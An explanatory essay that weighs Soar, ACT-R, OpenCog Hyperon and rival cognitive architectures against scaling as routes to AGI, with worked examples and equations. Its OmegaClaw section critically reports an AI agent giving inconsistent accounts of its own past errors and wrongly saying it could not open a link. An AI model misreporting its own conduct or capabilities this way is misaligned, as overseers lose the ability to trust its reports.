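# Are cognitive architectures such as OpenCog, Soar and ACT-R a viable route to AGI?

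## What is a cognitive architecture, and how do Soar and ACT-R work?

A cognitive architecture is the part of a mind, or of a program built to work like one, that stays the same from task to task. It consists of memories, learning methods and a control process that determines what the mind or program does next. An architecture can't do anything until it has content, meaning knowledge, skills and parameter values, and this content changes with the task. On this view, a chess player and a cook have the same architecture but different content.

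Researchers have been building such architectures as working software for more than forty years. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used. One survey found nearly 50 active architectures, including OpenCog, whose designers explicitly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can learn and perform roughly the full range of tasks that people can. There is no agreed test for AGI, so people sometimes disagree about whether a design could reach it because they disagree about what would count.

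"Cognitive architectures are a viable route to AGI" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one reading may do little for another:

- An architecture, once it has content, suffices for AGI with little help from large trained neural networks.
- Large trained networks supply much of the ability, but AGI needs an architecture around them to provide memory, goals and control.
- Architectures are valuable only as theories of the human mind, and AGI will come from somewhere else.

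### Newell's argument for a single theory

Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and AI at Carnegie Mellon University, did the most to make the case for looking for one fixed design behind all thinking. His *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972) commented on an experimental psychology symposium whose papers he admired but could not fit together. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied and 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether mental processing is serial or parallel. Thirty more years at that pace would bring perhaps a hundred more phenomena and forty more questions. Newell doubted that they would add up to a science, because the old questions were never settled. One was why people who hear different items in each ear at once find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to alternate. It had prompted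 hundreds of papers over 18 years, and *Science* had just published another explanation.

Newell thought the problem was that people are programmable. The same person can do the same task by different methods, depending on goals, background knowledge and small details of the payoff, so an experimenter can learn little from a reaction time without knowing which method produced it. To narrow down the possible methods, a theory has to specify the control structure, which determines which basic operation comes next. Newell compared it to the programming language Fortran, where you can't work out which programs someone could write from a list of the operations (add, take a logarithm, store a value) unless you also know the rules for ordering, looping and branching. The best-known memory model of the day, by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, described the memory stores precisely but had no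 control structure, so its users in effect made up a new control process for each task.

One remedy Newell proposed was a single program that would take the instructions for many small experiments and perform them all. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), this idea occupied much of his later career and led to Soar, which he worked on until his death in 1992. His 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* gave the research programme its name. *Anatomy of a Task* quotes a definition of a unified theory as a "single set of mechanisms for all of cognitive behavior".

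The argument is about constraint. A model of one task has enough free choices to fit almost any result, while a model that must do fifty tasks with the same memories and learning methods has far fewer. That seems to protect psychology from endless rival explanations, which is a good reason for psychologists to build architectures. The argument extends to AGI only if the fixed mechanisms are the hard part and content will follow once they are right. Newell does not argue for that premise in his paper, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

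### One decision in Soar

Newell developed Soar in the early 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and Laird has led the work since. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cycle that repeats for as long as the agent runs. Soar takes in perceptions, works out what it could do, selects one option, applies it and sends out any commands. These options, called operators, can be external actions, such as moving a block, or internal ones, such as adding two numbers or looking something up in memory.

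Soar's skills consist of production rules, if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory, which holds the information currently in use. Soar fires all matching rules together, whereas many rule-based programs pick just one. Soar chooses later, among operators. Some rules propose operators, others compare the proposals, and others carry out the selected operator.

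Suppose blocks A, B and C stand on a table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block can move only if it is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. The agent has a rule that proposes moving one block onto another whenever the goal includes that placement and both blocks are clear.

1. The rule matches twice, so Soar has two candidate operators: put A on B, and put B on C.
2. A fixed decision procedure looks for preferences, which are judgements that other rules supply, such as "this operator is better than that one" or "reject this one". It finds none. The operators tie, and Soar has reached what its designers call an impasse.
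3. The impasse automatically opens a subproblem (a "substate"), a separate workspace in which the agent can reason about the tie without disturbing the original situation. The same cycle of proposing, selecting and applying operators runs inside it.
4. There the agent looks ahead, using rules that describe what each move would do. If A goes onto B first, B is covered and cannot move onto C. If B goes onto C first, A can then go onto B, and the tower is finished.
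5. The agent adds a preference for moving B first. The tie is gone, Soar discards the subproblem, and the agent moves B.

As soon as the preference appears, a learning mechanism called chunking traces back through the rules that produced it and collects the facts about the original situation on which it depended. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, with variables in place of the particular blocks. Here, the rule is roughly "if the goal is X on Y and Y on Z, all three blocks are clear, and both moves are available, prefer to put Y on Z."

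When the agent next meets the problem, the new rule fires as soon as the two proposals appear and supplies the preference before the decision procedure runs. No tie arises, so the agent doesn't need to open a subproblem and search. The rule also applies to three other blocks in the same arrangement.

This scheme is attractive because one mechanism serves several purposes. Soar has no separate planning module, because an agent with models of its actions plans when a tie opens a subproblem. The agent breaks large tasks into steps the same way. It can select "fetch the stapler" without any rule that performs it directly, reach an impasse, and fill in the smaller operators in the subproblem. The agent also responds to changes while it deliberates. If someone removes all the blocks but one, the surplus proposals disappear and the impasse ends.

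Chunking only compiles reasoning that the agent could already carry out. The block-stacking agent had to know beforehand that a covered block cannot move, and if its model of its actions had been wrong, it would have compiled a wrong preference. Chunking also requires the reasoning in the subproblem to be deterministic, so Soar does not use it when numerical preferences settled the choice. The agent gets information from outside in other ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts numerical preferences according to reward, and Soar uses these only when the other preferences leave the choice open. Episodic memory stores a snapshot of the situation after every decision. Semantic memory holds general facts, which the agent must store deliberately or receive from its builders. Chunking can then turn conclusions the agent draws from these memories into rules.

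### What Soar agents have done, and what Laird finds missing

The largest Soar system is TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot from the 1990s with more than 8,000 rules. It flew all the US tactical air missions for fixed-wing aircraft in training simulations, changed plans mid-flight and communicated in standard military language. Soar agents have also controlled more than 20 real robots, and some have run for 30 days without interruption.

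Rosie, in development since 2011, bears more directly on generality. Whereas programmers wrote TacAir-Soar's skill into it, Rosie learns new tasks while running, from a person who explains them in English, often in a single teaching session. It has learned over 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. For each, it learns the goal, the legal actions, the ways to fail and the special vocabulary, such as what "captured" means in that game. It has also learned to make deliveries with a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol rooms and raise the alarm if there is a fire. Rosie still starts with a lot of built-in knowledge for understanding instructions, and it cannot handle unrestricted English.

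Laird presents Soar as a set of fixed building blocks for agents whose abilities "approach those found in humans". This is a claim about AI, and it comes close to the view that an architecture is enough. But when he graded Soar on 15 capabilities, many of them from Newell's 1990 list, he gave eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". The "yes" grades included acting in real time, pursuing goals and reasoning with symbols. Language, social life, metacognition, emotion and learning from experience were graded "partial". Laird was stricter on learning than Newell, who had given Soar a "yes" in 1990. The two "no" grades were for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge.

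Laird himself cautions that a capability shown in some agents may not be broad enough for every task, and that a stricter grader would change many of the passes to "partial". He wrote that after forty years with the system, it still felt as though essential elements were missing. He most missed the ability to "bootstrap", meaning to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and grow into a capable agent across many tasks. Rosie does not get far without close human guidance, and it cannot form new abstract concepts on its own. Laird leaves open whether the gap in common sense comes from a shortage of content or from a fault in the architecture, which more knowledge would not fix.

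### How ACT-R remembers and chooses

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, developed ACT-R over roughly the same period. As *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) describes, the first version was called ACT, for "Adaptive Control of Thought", and became ACT-R in the 1990s after Anderson added a mathematical approach he called rational analysis.

Soar's working memory can hold as much as its rules put there, whereas ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers that each hold one item. One buffer holds the current goal, another holds whatever was just retrieved from memory, and others are for vision and movement. Rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. To add 3 and 4, an ACT-R model might fire a rule that requests a fact about 3 and 4, wait for memory to put "3 + 4 = 7" in the retrieval buffer, and then fire a second rule that writes down 7. Only one rule fires at a time, and in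 models of people each firing takes about 50 milliseconds.

When several rules match, ACT-R favours the one with the highest utility, a running estimate of how well the rule has paid off, with some random noise so that weaker rules occasionally get a try. After a reward, each rule that contributed moves part of the way towards the reward it received, less the time it had to wait:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(R - U_{\text{old}})$$

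For example, a rule might have a utility of 5 and a learning rate α of 0.2. If a reward of 14 arrives two seconds after the rule fires, R is 12 and the utility rises to 6.4. The utility would rise more if the same reward arrived sooner.

Memory works on a similar principle. Each stored fact has a base-level activation B, which reflects how recently and how often the model has used it:

$$B = \ln \sum_j t_j^{-d}$$

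Here each t is the time since one past use, and d sets how fast the benefit of that use decays. When nothing else adds activation, retrieval takes F × e^(−B) seconds, where F is a scaling constant. For a fact used 10 and 100 seconds ago, with d = 0.5 and F = 1 second, the two uses contribute 0.316 and 0.1, which sum to 0.416. B is then about −0.88, and retrieval takes about 2.4 seconds. If the fact goes unused for another 90 seconds, retrieval slows to about 5.8 seconds. With one more use a second before the original test, retrieval would have taken about 0.7 seconds instead of 2.4. If a fact's activation falls low enough, retrieval fails.

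Practice also changes the rules. When two rules fire in succession, ACT-R can merge them into one that skips the memory lookup between them, so that "3 + 4" leads straight to "7". The merged rule starts with a low utility, and ACT-R selects it only after recreating it many times. Soar's new rules work immediately. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, reports that his group had to change Soar to require repeated learning when it wanted to match human skill acquisition closely. Learning a rule in one go is an advantage for an agent but can be a mistake in a model of people. Similarly, ACT-R's narrow buffers help explain human limits, but they lead builders of practical agents to add special-purpose buffers.

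ACT-R explains results such as those of Anderson's 1974 "fan" experiment. Volunteers memorised sentences such as "the hippie is in the park", in which each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences, and later picked out the sentences they had studied. They took an average of 1.11 seconds when the person and the place each appeared in one sentence, 1.20 seconds when each appeared in two, and 1.36 seconds when each appeared in three. In ACT-R, the person and the place both pass extra activation to the facts that mention them, and each fact gets less when there are more of them. In the simplest version of the equations, this makes retrieval time proportional to the number of sentences in which each appears. If retrieval takes 0.125 seconds in the easiest case, and reading and responding take up the rest, the predicted times are 1.11, 1.235 and 1.36 seconds. The first and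 last match the data because they were used to fit the model, and the middle one is 0.035 seconds too high.

Soar's designers also adopted the idea of activation for semantic memory. A Soar model used it on a word puzzle in which people must find the word that links three others ("cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage"). The model's results closely matched how hard people found the different puzzles, with an R² of 0.98.

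ACT-R has served mainly for models like these, and *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* reports more than 700 related articles. Anderson does not appear to have offered it as a route to AGI. Laird says ACT-R's primary goal is to model human behaviour and Soar's is to build general AI agents, though he notes that each has also been used for the other purpose. The titles of Anderson's own works, *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004, with colleagues) and *How Can the Human Mind Occur in the Physical Universe?* (2007), also suggest that his aim was to explain the human mind. In 2003 he and Christian Lebiere graded ACT-R against Newell's criteria, which would matter to an AI builder as well, but they described this as a test for a theory of cognition. ACT-R's successes are therefore mostly evidence that architectures are good psychology. Lebiere has since gone further than Anderson.

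### The Common Model of Cognition and the brain

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed what they now call the Common Model of Cognition, a summary of what Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's later architecture Sigma agree on. According to the model, a humanlike mind has five parts: perception, action, working memory, a long-term memory for skills and a long-term memory for facts. There are no separate modules for planning or language. The parts run in parallel and communicate through working memory, apart from a direct link between perception and action. On each cycle the skill memory selects one act, and long stretches of thought are chains of these cycles. Learning is an automatic by-product of processing.

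In *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research* (The Conversation, 2022), all three researchers argue that building AGI amounts to building a simplified artificial mind. They say the Common Model can guide this work because humans are the only proven example of general intelligence. They give Rosie as an example of a system that approaches AGI this way.

How much the agreement between architectures proves is debatable. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object to the standard of evidence behind the claimed convergence and argue that the model has a glaring omission. The convergence calls for caution because designs that borrow from one another will converge whether or not they are right. Soar and ACT-R both grew out of work on production rules at Carnegie Mellon, and Soar took its account of memory activation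 from ACT-R.

Brain data offer a more independent check. Andrea Stocco and colleagues, Laird and Lebiere among them, ran one in 2021, and Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describe the method and extend it. The researchers matched each of the five parts to a brain region: working memory to the prefrontal cortex, for example, and skill memory to the basal ganglia. They then treated the model as a wiring diagram. Activity in each region changes according to

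$$\frac{dy}{dt} = Ay + Cx$$

where y is the activity of the five regions, A contains the strengths of the connections that the diagram allows, and Cx is the influence of outside events. Rival diagrams kept the same five regions and wired them differently. Some routed everything through a different hub, and others arranged the regions in a hierarchy from perception up to action. For each diagram the researchers fitted the strengths to brain scans and asked how well it reproduced the recorded activity, with a penalty for complexity. In the 2021 study the Common Model beat its rivals on tasks that included language, mathematics, working memory and social inference.

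Sibert and colleagues repeated the comparison on 168 people who were lying still with no task, this time with six rival models. The Common Model again fit best. The odds in its favour exceeded 10^250 against every rival, but that figure multiplies the evidence over everyone in the sample and works out at roughly 30 to 1 per person. A separate analysis, which allowed different people to have different wiring, gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the best fit for more people than any rival. Connection strengths at rest resembled those during tasks about as closely as the tasks resembled one another.

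This is decent evidence that the diagram captures something about how large brain regions influence each other, but weak evidence about AGI. The test concerns which of five regions drive which others, so any program with the same wiring would make the same prediction, whether its skill memory held production rules, a neural network or nothing useful. The test doesn't involve utilities, impasses or chunking. The competition was also limited, because the Common Model is one of the rival hub designs plus a direct link between perception and action. Sibert and colleagues acknowledge that the Common Model is only the best of the models tested so far, that their perception region covered only vision, and that the model omits large parts of the brain, including networks for attention.

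Even a perfect match would describe a brain that has already acquired its content through years of learning. It would not explain how an artificial system with the same layout could acquire its own. It also would not rule out other designs, and Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird grant that someone might build AGI in a way fundamentally different from human intelligence.

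## What is the case for OpenCog and its rivals in the AGI research community?

Researchers who want to build AGI, and not only explain the human mind, have had their own conference since 2008. The AGI Conference held its nineteenth annual meeting in San Francisco in 2026 and draws more than 500 people a year, in person and online. The nonprofit AGI Society runs it and publishes the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* twice a year. Its speakers also include researchers from well outside cognitive architectures, such as Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who are known for neural networks and reinforcement learning.

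Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, chairs the society and leads OpenCog, the community's most ambitious architecture. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2018) argues that humanlike minds are only a small percentage of the possible generally intelligent systems, so he doesn't share the Common Model's assumption that the human mind is the best guide. He looks for principles that any generally intelligent system must follow to run on affordable hardware. His main candidate is cognitive synergy, the idea that a mind needs several different methods of reasoning and learning that can help one another when one gets stuck.

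Goertzel has pursued this through a series of programs. Webmind, in the late 1990s, was a collection of software agents meant to run across the internet. Its successor, Novamente, kept all its knowledge in one central store, and in 2008 the team released much of Novamente's code as OpenCog. OpenCog proved hard to scale and use, so around 2020 its developers began rewriting it almost from scratch under the name Hyperon. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues say they believe the design is broad enough to reach human-level AGI and go beyond it. The ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, has since released an alpha version of Hyperon.

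### Atomspace, MeTTa and the methods that share them

Hyperon's memory is a graph called the Atomspace. Nodes stand for things and concepts, and links stand for relations between them. A link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links, so the graph can hold statements about statements, such as "Ann doubts that Bob is nice".

The graph also holds programs, written in a language called MeTTa. Suppose the Atomspace contains these two entries:

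- (Fact (Human Plato))
- (Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))

A MeTTa query can search for any implication whose condition matches a stored fact. The matcher finds that the entries match if $x is Plato and returns (Mortal Plato). The rule about mortality is an ordinary entry in the graph, so another program can look it up, reason about it, delete it or replace it with a better one. A MeTTa program can even rewrite all of its own code while it runs.

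Soar can also add rules to itself, but the chunking mechanism that writes them stays fixed. Hyperon's developers want to store the reasoning and learning methods themselves in the graph, where the system could improve them. But a system that can rewrite itself won't necessarily do it well. MeTTa's flexibility already causes trouble for human programmers. In one example from its developers, someone's code broke because a change to the matcher had given the comma a special meaning.

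Several methods work on the graph. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws uncertain conclusions from its contents. MOSES, an evolutionary method, starts from small programs, generates variations and builds on the ones that do best. Pattern mining searches for recurring structures, and clustering and "blending" create new concepts from old ones.

A system called ECAN allocates attention by giving every entry a short-term and a long-term importance. Importance spreads along links, much as activation does in ACT-R. Entries whose importance is above a threshold make up the "attentional focus", which serves as working memory. When an entry proves useful to a method, the method raises that entry's importance. The increase spreads to related entries, which become more likely to get processing time.

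### A worked inference

PLN's basic step is a deduction from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C", where each statement has a strength (an estimated probability) and a confidence. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard formula for the strength of the conclusion:

$$s_{AC} = s_{AB}\,s_{BC} + (1 - s_{AB})\,u, \qquad \text{where } u = \frac{s_C - s_B\,s_{BC}}{1 - s_B}$$

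The quantity u is the share of things outside B that are C.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 cycle (B) and 300 own a helmet (C). If 80% of students (A) cycle and 90% of cyclists own a helmet, what share of students own a helmet? Here s_AB = 0.8, s_BC = 0.9, s_B = 0.2 and s_C = 0.3.

1. Students who cycle and own a helmet make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of all students.
2. Cyclists own 180 of the 300 helmets. The other 120 belong to the 800 people who don't cycle, which is 15% of them.
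3. The 20% of students who don't cycle therefore contribute 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.
4. The total is 0.75, so PLN estimates that 75% of students own a helmet.

The estimate is right only if students who cycle own helmets as often as other cyclists do, and students who don't cycle own them as often as other non-cyclists. Goertzel calls this independence assumption crude, though he points out that other probabilistic methods make similar ones. Another PLN formula, based on modeling concepts as spheres in a space of features, gives 0.72 for the same numbers.

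PLN also needs a measure of how common B and C are, which depends on the context. In everyday life, a randomly chosen object is more likely to be a cat than a hydrogen atom, but the reverse is true across the universe.

A single step is easy, but a large graph allows an enormous number of steps, most of them useless, and the number of possible chains explodes as they get longer. The other methods also face combinatorial explosions. MOSES, for example, has far too many possible programs to try. Goertzel hopes that the methods run into this problem in different places, so that one can often make progress where another can't.

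### What cognitive synergy means, and who has measured it

Goertzel's 2018 paper makes this idea precise. A method is stuck when it can't find any step that is likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. Goertzel scores each state the method might bring about by multiplying four quantities: how well the state serves the goals, the confidence in that judgement, the method's estimated chance of reaching the state with the resources it has, and the confidence in that estimate. The highest score is the method's confidence that it can make progress, and its stuckness is 1 minus that score. If the four quantities for the best state are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.18 and the stuckness is 0.82.

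Two methods have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Goertzel turns this into an index by averaging how often such situations occur at different levels of stuckness.

His example of a rescue starts with a system that has concluded "Bob is nice" by logical inference and needs to reach "Bob is helpful". The direct logical route may be very expensive. The system could instead translate what it knows into a form that evolutionary learning can use, let that method find the answer, and translate the answer back into logic. Goertzel conjectures that where there is synergy, the detour will often be much cheaper:

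$$\text{cost}(\text{translate}) + \text{cost}(\text{evolve}) + \text{cost}(\text{translate back}) \ll \text{cost}(\text{infer directly})$$

The inequality matters more than the index because the index could be high even for methods that can't help each other. A chess program and a spellchecker would rarely get stuck on the same problem, but neither could use the other's unfinished work. Goertzel recognizes this and suggests that methods need to be similar enough to translate each other's partial results with little computation, but different enough not to get stuck on the same problems.

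The paper doesn't calculate the index, or the costs in the inequality, for any pair of working methods. Goertzel says that nobody had yet studied the synergy between clustering and blending systematically, and he calls his own arguments about synergy in OpenCog "hand-wavy". He had presented synergy as a hypothesis in *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (2011), and it still is one. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written after the 2026 conference, he said that his team did not yet have a battery of cognitive tests and that the mechanisms "might fail to synergize".

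The tests he now proposes would be an improvement. The team would run the system with no added mechanism, with each mechanism alone, and with every combination. Suppose logic and evolution each solve 5 more problems than the baseline when added alone, and 25 more when added together. The extra 15 beyond the combined 10 would be evidence of synergy.

General intelligence may appear only when all of the perhaps 20 mechanisms are in place, in which case disappointing results from a partial system would prove little. Goertzel replies that a good mechanism should still improve some measures when added on its own, even if the biggest gains come later. He therefore accepts that partial systems should show some results, which makes the lack of measurements since 2011 harder to excuse.

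### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw, an agent from 2026, is the first Hyperon system that a non-expert can talk to. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes it as ordinary language models with a "thin but real" layer of symbolic memory and reasoning on top. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and a little TypeScript. It runs continuously, keeps a long-term memory and can modify its own code.

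The main published evidence is a dialogue between Goertzel and an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick. Goertzel had used several language models to write a 30-page mathematical paper arguing that honesty is usually the best policy for an intelligent agent that can inspect and modify itself. Max objected that the proof assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty. It said it had once recorded seven beliefs about itself as honestly as it could, but five were inflated, and it hadn't noticed any of the five until a colleague called Kevin challenged it.

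Goertzel agreed and revised the paper. The new version requires scheduled audits that compare an agent's beliefs across different contexts, whether or not the agent suspects a problem. It also gives an upper bound on total dishonesty, with λθ − B in the denominator. Here λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden problems that audits expose, and B reflects the burden of honest repair. If audits expose nothing, θ is zero, and no penalty, however large, produces a bound. A few days later Max reported that it had written code for such audits.

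Max's objection was good, and the exchange shows that the agent can connect an abstract argument to records of its own past and return to the subject days later. The exchange is much weaker evidence about Hyperon, because language models can criticise a proof without any symbolic layer, and Goertzel doesn't compare Max with the same models given a plain text file for notes. It is also only one conversation, which he chose because it intrigued him, so it doesn't show how often the agent does this well.

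The dialogue is especially poor evidence that Max became more honest:

- Max's account of the key incident changed. At first, Kevin's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven. Later Kevin had caught two out of seven, and Max used that figure to estimate θ at 0.286. Goertzel doesn't comment on the discrepancy.
- Max began by saying that it couldn't open a Google Drive link, and it opened the link after Goertzel pushed back.
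- The post's subtitle says the agent "reprogrammed itself", but Max's last message on the subject says the new audits were not yet running in its continuous loop.

To test the claim, someone would have to switch the audits on, check the agent's statements about itself against its logs, and compare the error rate with and without the audits. Goertzel reports no benchmark results for OmegaClaw in either post. He says Max is far from human-level AGI, and he lists a single impressive demonstration among the things that shouldn't count as real progress.

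In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues described language models as possibly useful parts of OpenCog Hyperon, but far from its core. In OmegaClaw, by contrast, language models generate the agent's responses and the symbolic layer is thin. Anything the agent achieves is therefore much better evidence that large networks need an architecture around them than that an architecture could succeed with little help from such networks.

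Goertzel has forecast human-level AGI by 2029. He has been too optimistic before. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The condition in the title partly excuses him, since his projects never had anything like the money that later went into large neural networks. In 2026 he expected a "striking explosion in traction and capability" within three to twelve months, but added that nothing guarantees AGI will follow. His record is a reason to discount his dates. Even if AGI does arrive by 2029, that won't support his case unless OpenCog contributed to it.

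### Rival designs

**NARS.** Pei Wang, who worked on Novamente with Goertzel, thinks intelligence needs one logic for every kind of reasoning, built for a system that never has enough evidence or time. Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system can't guarantee that its conclusions are true, so a good conclusion is one that fits the evidence it could afford to consult. Temple University's *NARS as an AGI* sets out how NARS attaches two numbers to each belief:

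$$f = \frac{w^+}{w} \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

The frequency f is the share of the evidence that is positive, and the confidence c grows with the total amount of evidence w. The system weighs past evidence against a constant amount of future evidence, k. With k = 1, a system that has observed one black raven gives "ravens are black" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. After 100 black ravens, the frequency is still 1, but the confidence is 0.99. If the next raven is white, the frequency drops to 0.5 for the system that had observed one raven, but only to 0.99 for the system that had observed 100. Wang (2011) argues for keeping both numbers because the system couldn't work out from one alone how far to revise its belief.

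*DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) shows the logic at work. Given "a robin is a bird" and "a bird is an animal", each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, the program derives "a robin is an animal" with confidence 0.81. It can also learn to act. After two rounds of seeing food, grabbing and then having food, it grabbed when it next saw food and had the goal of having some. It learned quickly, but grabbing was the only action available and there was nothing else to notice. PLN began as an attempt to give the key ideas of NARS a probabilistic basis. Goertzel finds that strength times confidence is often about the same in both systems when there is no information about how common the concepts are.

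Larger tests of NARS are rare. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark of reasoning problems translated into NARS's language, but the benchmark includes only problems that the NARS engine answered correctly. It can therefore measure how well another system translates problems into that language, but not how often NARS reasons correctly.

Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's creators, built Sigma to get many abilities from a few general mechanisms. Rosenbloom (2025), in *In Search of Insight*, recalls that by the late 1990s he could see no way to extend Soar while keeping it simple. Laird kept extending Soar with new memories and learning modules, but Rosenbloom eventually started again. Sigma uses probabilistic graphical models, which are networks of variables with functions that specify which combinations of values are likely. The same calculation over such a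 network can recognise an object, retrieve a fact or choose an action, so perception no longer needs its own module. Early on, Sigma offered simple solutions to problems that had seemed intractable. But Rosenbloom struggled for years to reproduce chunking, Soar's way of learning from its own problem solving, and calls it "a major stumbling block". That counts against his approach, because such learning was the greatest strength of the older, less unified Soar.

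Ron Sun's CLARION architecture has two levels that learn from each other. The implicit level consists of neural networks, which learn by trial and error and store knowledge that the system can't explain. The explicit level consists of rules. When an action chosen by the networks succeeds, CLARION creates a rule for it, then broadens the rule if it keeps working and narrows it if it fails. In the other direction, explicit instructions guide behaviour until practice has trained the networks, as when a learner driver no longer needs to recite the steps. Sun argues that a system with only one level would miss the benefits of this interaction. His evidence is mostly that CLARION reproduces the results of experiments on human learning, so it supports CLARION as a psychological theory more than as a route to AGI.

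Stan Franklin based LIDA on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. Many small processes run at once and form coalitions around whatever they have detected. The coalitions compete several times a second, and the winner's content goes out to the whole system, which uses it to choose an action and to learn. LIDA's appeal is that it can decide what matters without a central controller that already understands everything. Franklin built its predecessor, IDA, to negotiate new postings with US Navy sailors by email, a useful but narrow task. Goertzel notes that it's unclear whether Franklin or Baars thinks the theory holds for minds unlike ours.

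**AERA.** Kristinn Thórisson, of Reykjavik University, doubts that people can design a general intelligence part by part, because it would have too many interacting pieces for any team to understand. He argues that the system has to build most of its own structure. AERA starts from a small seed of goals and knowledge, builds many tiny models of cause and effect, uses them to predict and act, and discards those that fail. Its best-known demonstration is an agent that learned to take part in a mock television interview by watching two people hold one. Thórisson's argument challenges every other design here, including OpenCog, whose builders chose its reasoning and learning methods by hand. AERA's builders still had to design the seed and the process that grows it, and the interview used a limited vocabulary and set of gestures, so it provides little evidence of how far that growth can go.

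## Has scaling made hand-designed architectures obsolete?

Like Thórisson, many researchers outside the AGI community doubt that people can design a general intelligence part by part. Their doubt came from watching simple learning methods overtake carefully designed ones as computers got cheaper. Their alternative is scaling, which means improving AI mainly by giving general learning methods more computing power and data.

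### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew the argument from 70 years of AI research. He saw the same sequence again and again:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program.
2. The program improves, which the researchers find satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which puts far more computation into search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

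The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later beat those statistical methods.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power will stay the same. If the power that a given budget buys doubles every 18 months, it grows only fourfold during a three-year project, so adding knowledge may well be the best way to get results in time. Over 15 years it grows about a thousandfold, and a method that can use all of it performs best.

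Much of this counts against the knowledge programmers put into cognitive architectures more than against the architectures' design. TacAir-Soar flew its missions because programmers had written thousands of rules about flying, and Rosie needs built-in knowledge to understand English. Sutton thinks that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that designers should therefore build in only methods that let an agent discover them. Soar searches in a subproblem when its options tie, and it learns through chunking. OpenCog's MOSES searches for programs, so to that extent the designers of both systems did what Sutton recommends.

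The last step is a bigger problem for these designs because it requires methods that keep improving as computation grows. With a thousand times the computing power, a Soar agent could look further ahead, but nobody has shown that it could learn common sense from a library of text. OpenCog's pattern mining and evolutionary learning could use the extra power in principle, but its developers haven't shown how much these methods would improve. Sutton also warns that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", which seems to apply to any architecture whose parts come from a theory of human thought.

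But his cases don't show that designed structure is useless. The vision networks he praises use convolution, a designed structure that applies the same small filter all over an image, though they contain much less design than the programs they replaced.

### Why predicting text might be enough

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took the argument further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3. This language model was 117 times larger than its predecessor and was trained only to predict text. Yet it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it.

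Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. If so, nobody has to design a planner or a separate memory for skills.

Gwern's explanation of why predicting text should lead to reasoning uses bits, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next character. A model that knows nothing and must choose among 256 possible characters has 8 bits of uncertainty. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense, while people reach about 0.7 bits.

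Gwern argues that the remaining gap, though small, contains most of what people mean by intelligence. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that doesn't understand gender and guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit in 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per character. Anyone would notice the mistake, yet it barely affects the score. Errors about whether a character is still alive, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer, affect the average score even less because they are rarer. A model can therefore remove the last fractions of a bit only by getting such things right.

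Size matters because small models can rely on shortcuts. A network can memorise thousands of sums, but with enough examples, storing them all takes more room than storing a procedure for addition, so training favours the procedure.

Gwern had long found this argument unconvincing. Perfect prediction might require understanding, but reaching it might also require more text than exists, or a different kind of network. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because its average error, or loss, kept falling along a curve that researchers had fitted to much smaller models:

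$$L \approx 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

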